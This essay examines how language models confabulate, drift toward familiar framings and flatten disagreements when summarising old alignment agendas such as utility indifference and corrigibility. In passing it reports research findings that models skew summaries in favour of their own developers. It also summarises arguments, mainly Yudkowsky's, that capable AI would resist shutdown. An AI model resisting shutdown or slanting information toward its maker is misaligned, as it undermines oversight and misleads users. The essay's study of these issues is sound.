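In Kosoy's own definition, a contribution gives each outcome in a finite set a weight of zero or more, and the weights add up to at most 1. If the outcomes are rain and no rain, giving 0.5 to rain and 0.3 to no rain is a contribution, even though the total is only 0.8. A homogeneous ultracontribution, the kind Kosoy's post uses, is a set of contributions that is closed, convex and downward closed. It includes its own boundary, every mixture of two members, and every contribution that results from lowering a member's weights.

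The glossary entry omits all three conditions and doesn't say that the object is a set or that the weights may add up to less than 1. It also fits things that aren't ultracontributions. For example, a forecaster might think it equally likely that the chance of rain is 0.2 or 0.6. This is uncertainty over probability in the ordinary sense, but the forecaster has attached a probability to each possibility, whereas an ultracontribution attaches none to its members.

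The developer responded to the complaint by saying that the instructions to the model might ask for an example equation wherever a post uses an equation to define a term. Kosoy doesn't seem to have replied in the comments. LessWrong stopped generating entries automatically for drafts because some authors might not want their drafts sent to an AI company, not because of errors.

The "ultracontribution" entry is too vague to count as a clear case of confabulation. Another entry, which a different reader mocked as redundant, changes the source slightly. Kosoy's post describes the standard model of ideal agency as Bayesian reinforcement learning "and more specifically, AIXI", which is a theoretical agent of that type. The glossary says that Bayesian reinforcement learning is part of the standard model "alongside AIXI", as if AIXI were something separate. An author reviewing the entry could quickly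 fix this, but a dormant agenda may have no author willing to do the review, which is the main safeguard against such errors.

### Experiments on unstated premises

The nearest measurements of gap-filling come from argument reconstruction, in which a model lists every premise of an argument, including the unstated ones. *ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025) applied this to criticisms in peer reviews of machine-learning papers. A model received the criticism and the paper, wrote out the premises and conclusion, and translated them into formal logic. A program then checked whether the argument was valid, meaning that the conclusion follows from the premises. The model also translated the logic back into English and judged whether it was faithful to the reviewer. If either check failed, the model received feedback and tried again, up to ten times.

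Without feedback, 89.5% of the reconstructions were valid, but human annotators rated their faithfulness at only 2.91 out of 5. After an average of about three rounds of feedback, all were valid and the rating rose to 4.47.

In one of the failures without feedback, a reviewer wrote that the researchers "could have tried" grouping their samples differently and using a single prompt, which might have reduced computing costs and would be interesting to see. The model invented the premise that researchers ought to do anything interesting that is open to them, and concluded that these researchers should have tried the alternative. The added premise makes the argument valid, but it turns the reviewer's suggestion into an obligation.

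Anyone can make an argument valid by adding the premise "if these premises are true, then the conclusion is true". In 2026 Ryu and colleagues tried the earlier system on more general arguments, including newspaper columns and entries from debating handbooks. All its reconstructions were still valid, but a judge model found them more faithful than a new system's in only 21.4% of cases, excluding ties. The earlier system often turned inductive arguments, which generalise from examples, into deductive ones.

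The new system checks separately whether a reconstruction is accurate, complete and free of unnecessary premises. GPT-5.2, given only a prompt and run at its highest reasoning setting, was nearly as faithful as the new system, winning 48.8% of comparisons, but only 80.8% of its reconstructions were valid. The new system ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also judged the comparisons, so the judgements may be biased in the system's favour. A human expert checked a sample of them and found 89.5% correct.

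One worked example is an argument that people who allow contraception should also allow abortion, because both prevent the development of a potential human being. The first draft added a general principle that if two practices both do this and one is allowed, the other should be too. The draft was valid, but the judge rejected it as inaccurate because the principle would also cover abstinence. The second draft limited the premise to contraception and abortion, and passed. The original argument also included the point that the comparison is even closer for the morning-after pill. The software had removed this point from the first draft because the proof didn't need it, and the final version omits it too. Someone reconstructing an agenda might well want to keep such an aside.

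On average, about 41% of the premises in the new system's reconstructions were unstated in the original. The system supplied those premises itself, so the figure partly reflects how much it adds. But the arguments were short, and any missing premise had to make the conclusion follow, which limited what the system could add. The possible reasons why a team stopped work are much less constrained.

### An invented rationale in the ledger

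The student's ledger has no passage showing that Soares and colleagues gave up utility indifference, which leaves room for confabulation. As an invented illustration, suppose the student asks why they gave it up and the model answers:

"Soares and colleagues abandoned utility indifference because the correction depends on an estimate of the agent's normal utility given no press. That estimate takes more computation with every successor the agent builds, so the method could not scale to realistic machines."

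This sounds informed because it mentions a real part of the formula, and the method does have problems with successors. The source ledger separates what the paper supports from what it doesn't.

| Claim in the reconstruction | Passage | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The correction uses the agent's expected normal utility given no press. | Section 3, equation 13 | Stated |
| The estimate becomes more expensive with every successor. | None found | New |
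| The authors abandoned utility indifference. | None found; a later text would have to show it | Unknown |
| They did so because of the expense. | None found | New: delete |

Only the first row is correct, and it doesn't explain why anyone stopped working on the agenda. The paper proves that the agent has an incentive problem with successors, because it won't give up any normal utility to keep them obedient. The model mentioned successors but described a different problem.

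The ledger works here because each claim has its own row. If the student had entered the whole answer as one claim, equation 13 would have seemed to support all of it. The word "because" deserves its own row too, since a text may confirm that two things happened without connecting them.

### Getting the model to leave a gap open

A student can ask the model to label each step of the reasoning as either stated in the source, with a supporting quotation, or inferred. Searching the source for a quotation takes seconds and shows whether the model invented it. But the model generates the labels the same way it generates the rest of its answer, so it may label a step as stated and support it with a real quotation about something else.

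A second model isn't a dependable check on this. In the *ReviewScore* experiments, eight models judged whether reviewers' criticisms and questions rested on mistakes about a paper. Most scored between 0.4 and 0.5 on a scale where 1 means catching every faulty point without a false alarm. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. People also misread papers. The annotators found that 15.2% of the weaknesses listed by the human reviewers rested on mistakes about the paper.

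The student can also ask the model for several incompatible reasons, with a passage that favours each one over the others. If the model argues equally well for all of them, the student shouldn't report any as the authors' own. Asking the same question in separate sessions can also help, because, as *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes, confabulated answers often vary from one run to the next. The student can conclude much less from consistent answers. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 every time, though there is one. A popular explanation could recur in the same way without any support in the texts.

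The student should also tell the model that "the texts do not say" is an acceptable answer. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question, with one point for a correct answer, a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong one, and zero points for "I don't know". At a threshold of 0.9 the penalty is 9, so a guess with a 40% chance of being right scores 0.4 − 0.6 × 9 = −5 on average. (For a threshold of 0.75 the paper gives the penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3. A model summarising the paper might correct the error without mentioning it.) They propose this for benchmarks, and it is less clear what "90% confident" would mean for a reason that nobody can check.

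In a 50-item test, *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) found that an instruction to abstain was enough to stop GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from answering when they should have declined. But both models also declined to answer 10% of the questions they could have answered. The test was small and the models are now old, but these wrong refusals matter for an agenda because a model that wrongly reports a gap hides a reason the authors gave. The student should search the texts, including the comment threads, for a stated reason before writing "unknown" in the ledger.

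## Drift toward familiar framings

Drift occurs when a model replaces an agenda's own concepts or problem with more familiar ones. It can happen even when the agenda's authors wrote everything down. In the invented answer about the 2013 planning note, for example, the model turned the note into a warning about reward hacking, even though the note stated its problem.

### Words, concepts and problems

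Changing only the words does little harm, as when Arbital uses different symbols for the two utility functions. Changing a concept is worse, because the new concept may allow conclusions that the original doesn't. If the problem itself changes, the agenda's results appear as answers to a different question.

All three changes can occur in a few lines. The following summary of the shutdown problem is made up for illustration, and no model produced it:

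"The shutdown problem is how to train a chatbot to stop when told to. Soares and colleagues proposed giving the chatbot the same reward for stopping as for finishing its task, so it has no reason to ignore the user. Chatbots trained this way may still miss a stop request with unfamiliar wording, so the main open task is to collect more varied training examples."

| Invented summary | 2015 paper | What changed |
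|---|---|---|
| An instruction to stop | A press of the shutdown button | Mostly the words: both are signals to shut down |
| Reward, which shapes the chatbot during training | Utility, which the finished agent already maximises | The concept |
| How to make a chatbot obey | Which utility function would make a perfect maximiser accept shutdown | The problem |

The summary sounds right because it keeps one feature of the proposal, the equal value of working and stopping. But Soares and colleagues assume an agent that already maximises exactly the function its programmers gave it, so better training can't help. Their corrected agent would still gain 0.1 by not making the heavy machinery obey the button.

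A contrast question has different answers under the original agenda and its familiar substitute, so it exposes the change. In this case, the question is "If training worked perfectly, would the problem be solved?" The answer is yes for the chatbot in the summary and no for the agent in the paper.

### The pull of the familiar reading

Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of new evidence on a probability, offers a simple picture of why this happens. Suppose that a phrase has the familiar meaning in 19 of every 20 texts that use it. Before anyone looks at the particular paper, the odds are 19 to 1 for the familiar reading. Suppose also that each relevant passage in the paper is three times as likely to appear if the unusual reading is correct. If the passages are independent, each one divides the odds by 3, so after $n$ passages

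$$\frac{P(\text{familiar} \mid \text{passages})}{P(\text{unusual} \mid \text{passages})} = \frac{19}{3^n}.$$

One passage lowers the odds of the familiar reading to about 6.3 to 1. After two passages the odds are 19 to 9, so the familiar reading still has a probability of 68%, although both count against it. A third passage makes the odds 19 to 27, which gives the unusual reading a probability of 59%. Raising that probability above 95% takes six passages in total.

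So if retrieval software supplies only two of the passages, the best guess is still wrong, and the answer would not show the 68%.

The numbers are invented, and the model is greatly simplified. Passages by one author are rarely independent, so repeating a definition three times in the same words adds little evidence. A single explicit sentence, such as "this problem would remain even if training were perfect", could favour the unusual reading by far more than 3 to 1. Real summaries can also blend two readings, as the invented one does, whereas the calculation allows only one.

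The formula also assumes that each passage has the same effect whatever surrounds it. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, found that this was not true of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a small model. For example, they told it to interpret "letter" as "mouse", then had it complete a sentence about a cat chasing something tiny and grey. Across 870 word pairs, such instructions raised the average probability of the redefined word ("letter" in this example) from 0% to 59%. But when an ordinary sentence about a mouse eating crumbs came between the instruction and the sentence to complete, "mouse" became the more likely completion again. The ordinary sentence had almost no effect without the instruction, so the combined effect was not the sum of the separate effects. An agenda's texts often use a term in both its special and its ordinary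 sense, so a definition at the top of the prompt may lose its effect further on.

### Ordinary words with special meanings

Contracts give familiar words special meanings too. In one distribution agreement, "Trademarks" covers only the names in an attached list. A later clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. A model given only this clause wrongly answers that the distributor must report the use of a confusingly similar name that isn't on the list. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, tested models on many such cases, using multiple-choice questions about contracts, online communities and two invented workplaces, a trading desk and a restaurant group.

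For the workplaces, they could control the vocabulary. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wasn't given definitions, it got 36.5% of the questions about redefined common words wrong, compared with 12.7% for invented words and 4.2% for words used in their usual sense. DeepSeek V4 Flash made more errors, but the three kinds of words ranked in the same order. The invented words were the rarest, so rarity wasn't the main difficulty. A reader who meets an unknown word can at least tell that something is missing.

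On this evidence, an agenda that coined a term like "ultracontribution" is probably less prone to drift than one that borrowed the everyday word "indifference". In ordinary English, someone indifferent to a button leaves it alone, but the agent in the 2015 paper builds an arm to press it.

Asking the model again gives little protection against wrong answers. DeepSeek answered 229 of the 761 workplace questions wrongly at first, and on 93 of those it repeated the same wrong answer in all ten further attempts. On redefined common words, neither its stated confidence nor the agreement among its answers helped much in telling wrong answers from right ones.

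Giving DeepSeek the source's own definition raised its accuracy on these questions from 70% to 97%. When Wu and Xiao had the model write its own explanation of the term instead, accuracy reached only 71%, because the explanation fixed 86 errors but introduced 79. A student who asks a model to define an agenda's terms before summarising it may therefore only get the familiar reading stated explicitly.

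For the contracts, the source definition fixed only about half of the errors. Some of the remaining errors may be mistakes in the answer key, which a model drafted. Two other models checked 20 questions from each set, and both agreed with the key on only 13 of the contract questions, compared with 18 of the workplace questions.

### Models and their developers' methods

Models sometimes drift toward a framing other than the field's most common one. In 2024 Demski reported that whenever he discussed alignment with Claude, it tried to bring in Constitutional AI as the solution to the problem at hand. Constitutional AI is a training technique from Claude's developer, Anthropic, in which one model judges another's answers against a written list of principles. Demski wrote that Claude's arguments for the technique's relevance were sometimes incoherent, but that its enthusiasm was consistent. He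 also recalled a conversation, which he could no longer find, in which Claude championed understanding neural networks "weight by weight" over more theoretical approaches.

Demski thought this was a side effect. He had heard from a source he considered reliable that Anthropic only wanted Claude to know some basic facts about itself. He believed large models can generalise widely from a little extra training, so Claude went from knowing about the technique to promoting it. He wasn't sure how. Claude might have picked up people's habit of defending their own background, or it might have learned that someone who explains an idea in depth usually likes it. A commenter suggested that the cause was more direct, because the technique itself trains a model to embrace its constitution.

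Like his remarks on invented references, this is one researcher's testimony about old models, but it describes a serious risk for dormant agendas. A model would describe a theoretical programme from 2013 as an early attempt at whatever the model's developer does now.

Later experiments have tested whether models favour their developers, but not whether they favour their developers' research methods. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models preferred the company behind whichever model they were told they were. When told they were a fictional model called Kingo, they preferred Kingo's fictional maker, Ramp AI. They can't have learned this preference from training on text about the company. Knowing its own name might be enough to give a model some of the same bias, so Demski's explanation may not be needed.

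*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest test to a literature summary. An imaginary user has an interesting job at one AI company and a better-paid but duller offer from another, and asks only for relevant research papers with two-sentence summaries. One such paper, from 2001, describes how employees reshape their own jobs, which can suggest that the dull job needn't stay dull. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 15% of answers when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic, but in 50% when the offer came from Anthropic, and in that case it also summarised the paper as more favourable to leaving. OpenAI's models showed no such bias on this task, and Google's showed a slight bias against Google. The researchers had developed most of their tests on Claude, so the comparison between companies isn't entirely fair.

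In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. On a scale from 0 (no favouritism) to 1 (maximum), xAI's models scored 0.15 in favour of their own company, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Google's, Meta's and Alibaba's models showed no clear favouritism. Among the models from each of the other four companies, the newest was the least partial, though it may also have been better at recognising a test.

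Together these results make Demski's observation more believable, but a bias about a company's reputation needn't extend to its techniques. It would be easy to test this directly by giving models from several developers the same dormant agenda and counting how often each model's output mentions its own developer's methods.

### Open questions that sound answered

More generally, models drift toward the nearest published paper. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) took 40 research questions from papers newly accepted at the Conference on Language Modeling. The papers had appeared after the models were trained, and peer reviewers had accepted them as new. For each question, six systems searched the earlier literature, which excluded the paper that answered it, and told an imaginary researcher whether anyone had studied the question. In a fresh session, each system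 then saw the papers it had found and had to answer YES or NO.

GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions unstudied when it had to choose between "studied" and "unstudied", but it said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. In most of its other answers, it acknowledged that the question was open but described related work as having mostly answered it. Zyskind calls the difference between the two percentages the reporting gap.

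| System | Judged unstudied when forced to choose | Plainly called open in the ordinary answer | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 8% | 90 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 38% | 62 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 35% | 57 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 70% | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98% | 68% | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 48% | 30 |

Calling an open question "partly studied" can be fair, but the systems also exaggerated what the cited papers had done. In 43 cases they claimed that a paper answered the question or differed from it in only one core part, and an independent check by a model found 34 of these claims wrong. The systems themselves rejected 31 of those 34 when they checked the papers separately. They also had no general difficulty making plain statements. On a separate set of questions that earlier papers had answered, they said so in 88% to 100% of ordinary answers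 when they had the answering paper.

To find out what caused the hedging, Zyskind took published questions and changed one or two core parts, such as the method or the setting, so that no known paper answered them. Each system received four papers, including the one behind the original question. When Zyskind replaced that paper with one that matched only in topic, the share of hedged answers fell from 61% to 33%. The questions stayed the same, so the original paper caused much of the hedging.

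The swap reduced hedging by about 50 points in OpenAI's systems but changed it little in Anthropic's. Memory may explain part of the difference. Anthropic's systems could recall most of the removed papers, and across all six systems the swap reduced hedging by 47 points when the system couldn't recall the paper but by only 14 when it could. A student therefore can't rely on keeping familiar work out of the prompt, because chatbot literature that a model learned in training can still shape its summary of a 2015 paper.

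Using more capable models may not solve this. Zyskind gave 22 models the same questions and papers and compared the results with a public index of capability. More capable models judged the questions more accurately but also had larger reporting gaps, with a correlation of +0.81 between capability and gap size. Part of this correlation follows from how the gap is defined, since a weak model that wrongly judges a question to be studied can't have a large gap. But on the accepted-paper questions, more capable models also called fewer questions plainly open. Among the 16 current models, the correlation between capability and gap size was weaker, at +0.59, and very uncertain.

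Zyskind reduced this drift by building each answer from a fixed template. The template first gives the model's separate judgment of whether the question is open, then states what the closest paper leaves unanswered, based on the model's own check of that paper. This raised the share of Astra's answers that plainly called the question open from 8% to 95%. When every system was given the same papers, the average share rose from 52% to 92%. Telling the models to state their judgment first raised the average only to 63%, because their later descriptions of earlier work still made the question sound partly answered. The template does not correct mistakes in the judgment itself.

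Judging novelty and reconstructing an agenda both require a model to distinguish an idea from the most similar well-known one. But judging novelty means comparing a question with the literature, whereas a reconstruction has to state what the authors meant, whether or not it was new. An account could correctly call utility indifference original and still get its formula wrong. The questions were also recent and mostly about machine learning, which models have learned well, and AI models rather than people classified the answers.

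The difference matters most for the remedy. Zyskind's systems could usually make the right judgment, so a direct question could elicit it. In Wu and Xiao's experiments, the model lacked the definition, and asking again mostly produced the same error. A student can't tell from a fluent summary whether the model has the right definitions, and so needs to supply the paper's definitions before asking direct questions about them.

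### Whether a second model would notice

Students may not catch the drift by asking a model from another company, because its answers may be similar. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time, and measured how similar the answers were. Average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 is the maximum. They warned that combining several models may not bring real diversity.

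*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) showed that these scores are less striking than they look. The original comparison was with answers to unrelated requests, which score about 0.11, so almost any two answers on the same topic would seem alike. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and these scored 0.70 to 0.72. Some excess similarity remained, since pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often as these different-idea pairs. Nobody has measured how similar people's answers would be, and "time is a river" is a very old human metaphor. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the unrelated answers only as a reference for the scale.

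The new analysis still found a strong favourite, with 80.5% of 750 time metaphors from 15 recent models using a river and the rest spread across many rarer ideas. Asking for originality made the wording more varied and the favourite less common, but didn't clearly increase the number of different ideas. Asking for "an unusual interpretation" of an agenda may similarly produce the usual one in different words.

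Unlike a metaphor, a reading of a source can be right or wrong, so Wu and Xiao's results are closer to the student's situation. DeepSeek failed on 78% of the workplace questions that GPT-6 Astra got wrong, compared with the 29% expected if their errors were unrelated. Some questions may be hard for every model, but two models that agree on the familiar reading still provide much weaker evidence than two independent confirmations. The student should therefore count the passages that support a reading rather than the models that agree on it.

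### Signs and remedies

The quickest check is a text search. If "training", "prompt" or "reward" is central to a summary but doesn't occur in the source, the student should find out which of the source's terms it replaced. The student should also search the summary for terms the source takes care to define, since drift often removes them. Phrases such as "essentially a form of" and "an early version of" are worth checking because they present the agenda as a version of something better known, much as the historians Skinner criticized read later doctrines into Marsilius.

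Another sign of drift is an example that no longer has a purpose. The arm that presses the button on tails makes no sense in the chatbot summary, because a chatbot that stops when asked wouldn't build one. A summariser would probably leave it out as a curiosity. The student should also be suspicious if the agenda's main obstacle, as summarised, has an easy standard solution, such as more varied training examples. The authors may have missed that solution, but more often the summary has changed the obstacle.

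To prevent drift, the student can add a column to the source ledger for the authors' own terms and the sentence that defines each one. Those sentences should go in the prompt beside the passages that use the terms, as well as at the top, because one ordinary sentence easily overrode an instruction in Goworek and Dubossarsky's experiment. Replacing a misleading word with an invented label until the summary is finished, such as "property K" for "indifference", may also help. Wu and Xiao found a lower error rate for invented words, which suggests that this could work, but nobody seems to have tested it on an agenda.

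Next, the student can adapt Zyskind's template. In separate sessions, the model answers narrow questions, such as "Does the paper assume that the agent already maximises the function it was given?" It then names the closest familiar idea and lists what that idea leaves out. The student writes the summary from the checked answers, starting with the difference. If the model writes the summary freely, the similarity may again outweigh the difference, as it did when Zyskind only asked for the judgment first.

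### Translation into current terms

One could argue that a dormant agenda needs translation into current terms, since few people will learn the vocabulary of a 2015 workshop paper. A translated account can show them why the agenda still matters. Rorty would call this rational reconstruction, and he thought it worth doing.

The reply is right about vocabulary. We could explain the shutdown problem to someone who knows only chatbots by asking, "Suppose training has worked perfectly, and the system pursues exactly the objective we chose. Which objective would make it accept being switched off, and build other systems that accept it too?" Almost every word is current, but the problem is still the one in the paper. Soares and colleagues could probably accept it as a description of their work, as Skinner's maxim requires. The chatbot summary fails that test because it describes a different problem.

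The contrast question should therefore have the same answer for a translation as for the original, and the original's results should still follow. If a translation replaces "utility" with "reward", the proof about successors no longer applies as it stands, because it concerns an agent that maximises a known function, not one shaped by training. A researcher may have a good argument that something similar holds for trained systems, but that argument should be entered in the ledger as new, under the researcher's name.

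Sometimes the familiar reading is correct. The prior odds are 19 to 1 in its favor because most authors use most words in the usual way, and a student who expects drift everywhere may invent an exotic agenda that nobody held. If the definitions, examples and stated obstacles all fit the familiar idea, the authors were probably working on it.

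## Disagreements and reservations that disappear

A summary can use an agenda's own terms correctly and still hide that its researchers disagreed or doubted some of their own claims. This flattening happens when a summariser leaves out a minority position, merges incompatible positions into one that nobody held, or states a claim without its conditions. Merging is probably the hardest to notice, because each part of the merged position comes from a real source.

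### Two views of corrigibility

Alignment researchers have argued for years about whether corrigibility is a stable property. In his 2017 essay *Corrigibility*, Paul Christiano argued that developers don't have to get it exactly right. His reasoning, quoted in the forum post *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, is that an agent normally prefers to build other agents that share its preferences. If it has a distorted version of what its overseer wants, it will pass the distortion on, and its successors may add to it. A corrigible agent prefers to build agents that share the overseer's preferences. It may know those preferences only approximately, but it knows that the overseer would want the approximation to improve. Christiano therefore describes a "broad basin of attraction", in which a system that starts close enough to corrigibility moves closer to it. He also uses "corrigible"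 in a broad sense that covers much more than accepting an off-switch.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, replied in 2018, and the forum discussion *I’m sure Eliezer has written about this previously* quotes the main passage. Yudkowsky thinks that corrigibility probably has a core simpler than human values as a whole. But he expects that core to be very hard to find by training on human-labelled examples, because he sees deference as "an unusually anti-natural shape for cognition". Roughly, he believes that almost any way of building a capable mind pushes it away from deferring. He later added that a machine can't bring the coffee if it is dead, so almost any goal gives it a reason to resist shutdown. He also warned that many arguments against accepting correction may not occur to a system until it is highly intelligent.

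An example with invented numbers shows how much Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree. Suppose that a system's preferences differ from its overseer's by 10%, and that each redesign multiplies the difference by $k$. On Christiano's view, $k$ is below 1 inside the basin. If $k$ is 0.5, five redesigns reduce the difference to about 0.3%. On Yudkowsky's view, $k$ is above 1 for capable systems. If $k$ is 1.5, five redesigns increase the difference to about 76%. A summariser who takes the midpoint gets $k = 1$, which means that the difference never changes, and neither of them believes that.

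The following summary is made up for illustration:

"Alignment researchers see corrigibility as a stable target, because a roughly corrigible system tends to become more corrigible. MIRI researchers add that corrigibility is hard to train, so developers should start close to it."

The words "add that" merge the two positions by presenting Yudkowsky's objection as advice on how to reach Christiano's basin. Yudkowsky doubts that a capable system would roll toward the bottom at all.

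The summary also omits people who accept only part of each view. Max Harms, who proposed CAST, expects an almost corrigible system to help its developers make it more corrigible, but he rejects Christiano's expectation that corrigibility will emerge from training a system to satisfy people's local preferences. *Simplifying Corrigibility* instead argues that researchers should reduce the concept to a bare minimum, and that a form of it concerning subagents is not anti-natural.

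Finally, the phrase "roughly corrigible" leaves out a condition. In one LessWrong discussion, a participant described the basin as very thin along some dimensions and very thick along others, and the discussion includes a second-hand claim that Christiano agrees. If the basin has that shape, a system could be nearly right in most respects and still fall outside it. Yudkowsky's claim also loses its restriction to highly intelligent systems. Because of that restriction, successful tests on weaker systems wouldn't refute him.

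The label "MIRI researchers" hides differences among people at MIRI. Yudkowsky wrote that MIRI had tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that lets itself be shut down without seeking shutdown. A commenter replied that his account left out myopia, an approach that Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, was still working on. Myopia would give an AI an extremely strong preference for the near term.

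People also simplify their own positions. According to *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a draft of the online resources for the MIRI book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* said that MIRI's unusual confidence really came from technical intuitions the researchers had gained from their own work. The post's writer thinks the book itself should have included this. A model that summarises only the book would report the confidence without that reason. It would also have no reason to mention a reservation from the discussion of Yudkowsky's view, where one participant said the work they had seen on a particular angle was tiny compared with a serious effort.

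### Why summaries flatten

One reason models omit disagreements is that fewer sources state them. Suppose a student gives a model ten posts, of which eight repeat the basin argument and two reject it. A five-sentence summary that kept this proportion would spend one sentence on the objection. A two-sentence summary would spend less than half a sentence on it, so the model may leave it out. But all eight posts could restate a single essay, so counting them is a poor way to judge how many independent reasons there are.

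Which view is in the minority also depends on the collection. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* observes that the basin idea motivates much of "prosaic" alignment research, which assumes that developers will build advanced AI with methods like today's. Yudkowsky would look like an outlier in a collection of that research, while Christiano would look like one in a collection of MIRI's publications.

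Another cause is the pressure to produce one coherent account. A rater who hasn't read the sources may take two incompatible claims for the summariser's mistake and mark them down. Once a model has written that researchers see corrigibility as stable, an objection fits more smoothly as a detail of that view than as a denial of it. Skinner criticised human interpreters for smoothing over contradictions in the same way.

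Summarizing removes conditions and qualifiers first because sentences are still grammatical without them. For example, "A corrigible agent, if it starts close enough, will probably improve its successors" becomes "A corrigible agent will improve its successors". Repeated rewriting removes more of them.

### How often conditions get lost

In one medical trial, researchers concluded that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with or without certain other treatments. The drug had no effect on their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B summarised this as dulaglutide being "an effective and safe treatment option" for blood sugar control in such patients, omitting the dose, the comparison with a placebo and the 26-week period.

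This example comes from Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They collected 4,900 summaries by ten models, 4,300 of journal abstracts and 600 of full medical articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category of people or things without giving a quantity, reported a result in the present tense, or recommended an action.

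Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. When the prompt just asked for a summary, 46 of DeepSeek's 100 summaries contained one, as did 89 of LLaMA 3.3 70B's. Subtracting the original 20 gives overgeneralisation rates of 26% and 69%. Across prompts, the rates for DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B were as high as 73%. Claude models did much better, with rates from −1% to 20%, and their summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. Most of the newer models did worse than the older ones.

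Peters and Chin-Yee compared the model summaries of full articles with human summaries from NEJM Journal Watch, where experts summarize medical research for other experts. The human summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The model summaries were significantly broader, with an odds ratio of 4.85 relative to the human ones. Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as "nearly five times more likely", but an odds ratio is not a ratio of probabilities. If 40% of the human summaries had contained a broad conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 76% of the model summaries did, which is less than twice the human rate.

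A prompt that told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The number of DeepSeek summaries containing a broad conclusion rose from 46 to 87, though the number for Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 31 to 24. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may bring them about, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant think of one, but they didn't test this. They also tried only one wording, and the overall effect only just passed their threshold for significance. A student could still ask for something more specific, such as a list of every condition attached to a claim. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to 0 instead of 0.7 reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

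The design has limits that matter for alignment. Peters and Chin-Yee judged only whether a conclusion was broader than the source, not whether the broader conclusion was justified. Most of their texts were medical, and two of their three signs of a broad conclusion would help little with theoretical work. Christiano's argument is in the present tense and concerns corrigible agents in general, so even a faithful summary would count as broad. The conditions to check in such texts are words like "if" and "probably", and the model in which a proof holds.

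The models date from March 2025 or earlier, and results for newer ones are mixed. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions about papers on microbes and cancer. Neither invented or distorted anything in 75 answers. But they left out more than smaller models did, and the models tended to omit the same information, so a second model may not supply what the first left out. The questions were also specific, which gives a model less freedom than a request for a summary.

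*Generics in science communication* (2026) compared how laypeople, scientists and newer models interpret unqualified claims such as "parental warmth is protective". It raises the possibility that models overuse such claims in summaries because they overestimate how credible the claims are.

Peters and Chin-Yee recommended Claude for summarising science, but that advice may not apply to other tasks. *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. With formal wording, Claude Opus 4.8 found the target answer in every case, compared with 73% for GPT-5.5. Yet scientific wording affected the Claude models more than the GPT models. The researchers claim this pattern only for the models they tested, not for each company's models in general.

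### How often positions get lost

Studies of public opinion come closer to measuring whether summaries omit minority views. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 3,000 written opinions on ten questions and 4,500 human assessments of machine-written summaries. They trained a small model on the assessments to score, from 0 to 1, how well a summary represents a given opinion, and used it to compare 18 language models.

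For two of the questions, the researchers gathered 1,000 new opinions each and asked the participants whether their view differed from that of most Americans. Every model represented the participants who said it did less well than everyone else. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI changes people's lives. The researchers also used software to pick out opinions with unusual content. For these, the average gap was 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Random groups of the same size differed from the rest by only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size alone doesn't explain the gaps.

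The gaps are still small, and the scoring model's judgments correlated only moderately with people's, at about 0.48. The two minorities hardly overlapped, which is the more useful finding for a student. People who felt they were in a minority often expressed uncertainty, for example by writing that they needed more data. The software picked out unusual reasons, such as the view that tariffs help restart conversations about race. Hesitant reservations and odd arguments in an agenda's texts are both at risk of disappearing, and a search for one may not find the other.

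A contribution's place in the text also affects how much attention a summary gives it. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarise 50 debates from the European Parliament. Most models neglected speakers in the middle of a debate relative to those at the start, the end or both. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention had no significant effect on this bias. The bias shrank when a model first extracted the issue, position, argument and proposal from each speech and then built the summary from these notes. Differences between party groups and between languages remained.

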